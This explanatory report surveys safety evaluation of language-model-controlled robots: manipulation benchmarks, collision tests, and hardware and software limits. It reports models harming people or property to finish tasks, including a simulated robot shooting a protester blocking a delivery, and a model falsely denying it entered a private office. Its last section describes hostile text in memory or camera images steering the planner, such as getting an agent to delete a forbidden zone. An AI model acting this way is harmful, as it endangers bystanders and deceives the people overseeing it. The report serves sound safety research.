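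In one physical test, GPT-6 Astra completed none of three grasps with a pair of five-fingered hands, but completed all three after people supplied written skills for grasping. Named skills did not help the same model in JustRUA, where it controlled simple grippers. Skills may therefore help more when the robot's hand is harder to control, though three trials per condition are too few to be confident.

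The team also argues for judging the whole episode instead of only its final state. In a simulated home that kept running while the model computed, the robot left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes. Checking only the final state would have missed this because the door was shut by then. The benchmark BEHAVIOR has a related flaw in a bacon-cooking task, where its condition for "cooked" remains true after the bacon burns.

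Language models are still far from solving real-robot benchmarks. Playground reports that the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, the physical-robot version of RoboDojo. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model tokens.

Factory trials can produce much higher figures by concentrating on one task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on 10 November 2026. In a trial with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, the humanoid Apollo 2 worked on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. The Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

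The combined system succeeded 96% of the time. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. If the system succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the confidence interval would be about 80% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, it would be 95% to 97%. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as one success. If 96% were the success rate for each bracket, a set of 20 would be complete and correct only 44% of the time, assuming independent errors.

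Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance fell only slightly when the system moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The model had a few weeks of extra training beforehand, so the trial is better evidence about prepared tasks than about unfamiliar ones. For other physical tasks, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

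## When module failures endanger people and property

A robot can bring the red mug to the desk but knock a glass jar off the counter on the way, and a check that covers only the mug would count this as a success. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such collisions happen by adding one obstacle, such as a wine bottle, to simulated tabletop tasks and instructing the agent in the prompt not to touch it. GPT-6 Astra, equipped with stored skills and a VLA, completed the task in 50.0% of 320 episodes, but completed it without moving the obstacle in only 18.8% of them. More than 60% of its successes therefore involved a forbidden collision. Some of these collisions were probably light, since the test counts any movement of more than 1 millimetre.

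A robot can also cause damage through the way it does a task. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlling a simulated robot were told only to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, then continued the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

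A robot with a harmless goal can also cause harm by acting on a wrong belief. For example, its memory may list a bottle as water after somebody has filled it with bleach. A robot can also endanger people while following its instructions exactly. During Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), in which company researchers programmed robot dogs, one dog followed its instructions and ran towards people until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

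Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes even if it acted as intended 99% of the time. The average success rate also does not show how serious those mistakes are, because it counts a dropped knife the same as a dropped sponge.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

Developers test most models for safety in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, checked whether the results carry over to robots by putting the five latest generally available Claude models through six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they responded in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude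 Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

These figures show that a model's good behaviour in text can greatly overstate how safe it is when controlling a robot. They don't estimate how often a household robot would do such things, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures.

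The office case combines two failures that need different remedies. A robot that enters the wrong room may have misread a door sign or lost track of its position, which better perception or a better map could prevent. Denying it afterwards is dishonest. An agent that was unsure could have said it might have gone in. Many of the false reports of success described earlier may have been honest mistakes, but Fable 5.1's denials contradicted what it knew or suspected. A position log that the model can't edit would let the user check what it says.

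The knife case is harder to classify from the count alone, because the model may have failed to recognize the knife or the toddler, or it may have recognized both and still handed the knife over.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) comes closer to separating perception from judgement by giving models the information that reveals the hazard in every setting, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Each of the 11 tasks combines an ordinary instruction with a hidden danger. In one, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. If the model declines, a scripted operator urges it up to three times to continue.

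Across six models, the share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models with open weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend.

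In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, so a failure to notice the hazard doesn't explain most of these cases. When the model acted step by step and received feedback, it flagged the hazard before acting in 55% of unsafe episodes and never mentioned it in 32%.

Alt's result for Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with the large drop Bhamidipaty and colleagues found in Claude models. One possible explanation is that Claude models usually respond well to a hazard that is clear from their input but often misread a scene they have to interpret themselves. The two studies also used different tasks, and only Alt's had an operator who applied pressure.

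Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, found that models controlling a robot often fail to refuse instructions they judge risky when asked directly. They tested twelve models on 91 dangerous household scenes in which the only safe response is to refuse. Ten models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the robot. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. These rates probably overstate the danger of plainly worded requests, because the researchers reworded the instructions to disguise the harm or give it an everyday reason.

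Asking a model directly about risk draws its attention to the hazard, which an ordinary instruction doesn't do. A harness could therefore ask about risk before each physical step, though this would add a model call each time and raise some false alarms. But a correct answer doesn't always prevent harm. GPT-6 Astra judged it risky to close a microwave door with a cat in the way, yet when it controlled the robot, it planned to avoid the cat and still hit it.

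Vision-language-action models (VLAs) almost never refused in this benchmark, and they caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. After further training on hazard-free demonstrations, they completed more of the safe tasks and also caused more harm. A low rate of harm is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate on similar harmless tasks.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares refusals in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. It reports that language models refused requests in chat but complied when controlling robot arms, although Chang and colleagues note that the study covers only five hand-picked tasks.

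### Where a hazard enters

*SafeMind* (2025) divides an agent's reasoning into four stages and builds test tasks for each. It also presents SafeMindAgent, which has a planner, an executor that turns the plan into named actions, and three safety checks. The first check finds written safety rules that apply to the instruction. The second compares each step of the plan with the objects in the scene and looks for further rules. The third reviews the final list of actions and returns it for correction if it breaks a rule. The table gives the share of safe responses with GPT-4o as the researchers added the checks one by one.

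| Stage | Example of a hazard | No checks | Instruction check | Plus plan check | Plus action check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | The user asks for hot water to be poured near a dog | 18.6% | 42.4% | 56.9% | 58.1% |
| Perceiving the scene | The user asks the robot to turn on a microwave with a cat inside | 37.2% | 56.1% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| Planning | The robot turns on the stove before filling the pot | 54.5% | 72.6% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
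| Acting | The robot pours the oil later than the instruction allows | 77.6% | 77.8% | 78.5% | 92.5% |

The action check helped most with explicit requirements, such as completing a step in time. The other two helped more with hazards that the agent had to infer. A general rule could also prevent harm that the agent hadn't recognized. In one example, the user asked the agent to put a heavy vase on a table where a cat was lying. The agent missed the danger to the cat but avoided the unsafe placement because of a rule about placing heavy objects stably.

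Overall, SafeMindAgent responded safely in 71.9% of cases and had a success rate of 93.8%. Five earlier agent designs, also using GPT-4o, responded safely in 28% to 47% of cases, with success rates of 81% to 94%. High task success was therefore a poor guide to safety. All seven models tested on their own, without an agent design, responded safely less than 40% of the time, but they date from 2025 or earlier.

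In the benchmark, the agent receives an instruction and a generated picture, and a judge based on GPT-4 reads its list of actions, so physical movement isn't tested. The checks also depend on rules that the researchers derived from 300 of the benchmark's own tasks, which they excluded from the test. Such rules are a weak defence against kinds of hazard they don't cover. The agent responded safely to 32.4% of dangerous instructions when the rules came only from tasks about the order of steps, compared with 58.6% when they came from tasks with dangerous instructions.

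### Limits enforced outside the model

An action can pass all of SafeMind's checks and still do damage when a robot's arm moves. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that reasoning in language leaves out forces, friction and timing, which determine whether a movement is safe. Engineers therefore set limits in software or hardware that apply to every command, whatever its purpose. The examples below are illustrative.

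| Limit | What it does | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Slows any command that exceeds a set speed | The arm slowly pushes the mug off the counter |
| Force cap | Stops the arm when it presses too hard | A sharp knife cuts skin with little force |
| Forbidden zone | Rejects any path into a marked area, such as a private office | The robot has the wrong position on its map |
| Collision check | Compares the planned path with known objects | The camera missed the glass jar |
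| Stop condition | Halts the robot on a signal, such as a person coming close | The robot halts with a hot pan above someone's arm |

A speed cap also makes a stop condition more effective. If the robot takes t seconds to react and then slows at a rate b, a robot moving at speed v travels this far before it stops:

```
stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b)
```

A robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 35 centimetres to stop when moving at 1 metre per second, but only about 4 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second.

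Some limits adjust a movement instead of blocking it. A safety filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping the robot out of danger:

```
minimize    ‖u − uₘ‖²
subject to  dh/dt ≥ −α h
```

Here uₘ is the original command, u is the corrected one, and h is the distance to the edge of the safe region. The constant α sets how fast the robot may approach that edge, and the permitted speed falls to zero as h does. AEGIS, which adds such a filter to the VLA π0.5, left obstacles undisturbed far more often than the VLA alone. But Xu and colleagues note that a filter can't choose a different route. AEGIS succeeded in 46.3% of episodes on tasks with two subgoals, compared with 54.3% for the VLA alone.

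SafeHarness, from the team behind BATON, checks the route before the arm moves. A segmentation model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and GPT-6 Astra proposes a path as a series of points. A separate program rejects the path if the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, and GPT-6 Astra must then propose another. Before each grasp or release, SafeHarness also checks whether the obstacle is next to the contact point. If it is, SafeHarness chooses an approach from the far side or turns the gripper.

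| System | Task completed | Obstacle undisturbed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.8% | 17.1% | Not reported |
| AEGIS | 67.5% | 68.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with skills and a VLA | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

The last three rows use the same scenes and starting conditions, so they give the cleanest comparison. The percentages for π0.5 and AEGIS aren't consistent with the same number of episodes, so they probably come from separate runs.

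Adding the skills and VLA made the agent more capable but also more likely to disturb obstacles. Xu and colleagues explain that it had learned the skills in scenes without obstacles and repeated them when an obstacle was present. Without the skills and VLA, the agent also left some obstacles undisturbed only because it failed before reaching them. The agent often mentioned the obstacle in its written reasoning but still took the shortest path. SafeHarness stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks every route against it, so the constraint still applies after hundreds of steps.

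The obstacle still moved in about 26 of the 320 episodes. On a real arm with GPT-5.5, it moved in 7 of 40 trials, compared with 22 without the harness. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the route check relies on approximate measurements and tests only whether the path comes too close to the obstacle. The benchmark also uses a single, stationary obstacle, which is easier to avoid than a child who walks into the kitchen.

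A geometric check also does not account for what an object is for or who will receive it. The robot could carry a knife to a toddler slowly, gently and along a clear path without breaking any of these limits. It could also pour bleach into a beaker of acid waste, one of the hazards in SayDo. Preventing such actions requires a check on what they mean, such as SafeMind's rules or a person's approval.

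### False or hostile text in the planner's input

Besides the user's request, the planner's context may include old notes from memory, messages returned by tools and words in camera images. Any of these may be false, and an attacker may have written them. Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to the lack of a strict boundary between a system's own rules and text from users or the surroundings. The model receives everything as input to the same decision, so it may treat a sentence that should only describe a kitchen as an instruction.

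Hostile text saved in memory can mislead the planner in later sessions, as any false entry can. Recording the source of each entry helps the harness treat outside text as information to check. The harness can also require the user's confirmation before the agent takes a risky action based on text that didn't come from the user.

Limits outside the model reduce the damage when these precautions fail. For example, a speed cap in the motor controller still applies when the planner uses a false note. This protection depends on the agent being unable to change the settings. If one of its tools can edit the list of forbidden zones, hostile text that reaches the planner could cause the agent to remove the private office from it.
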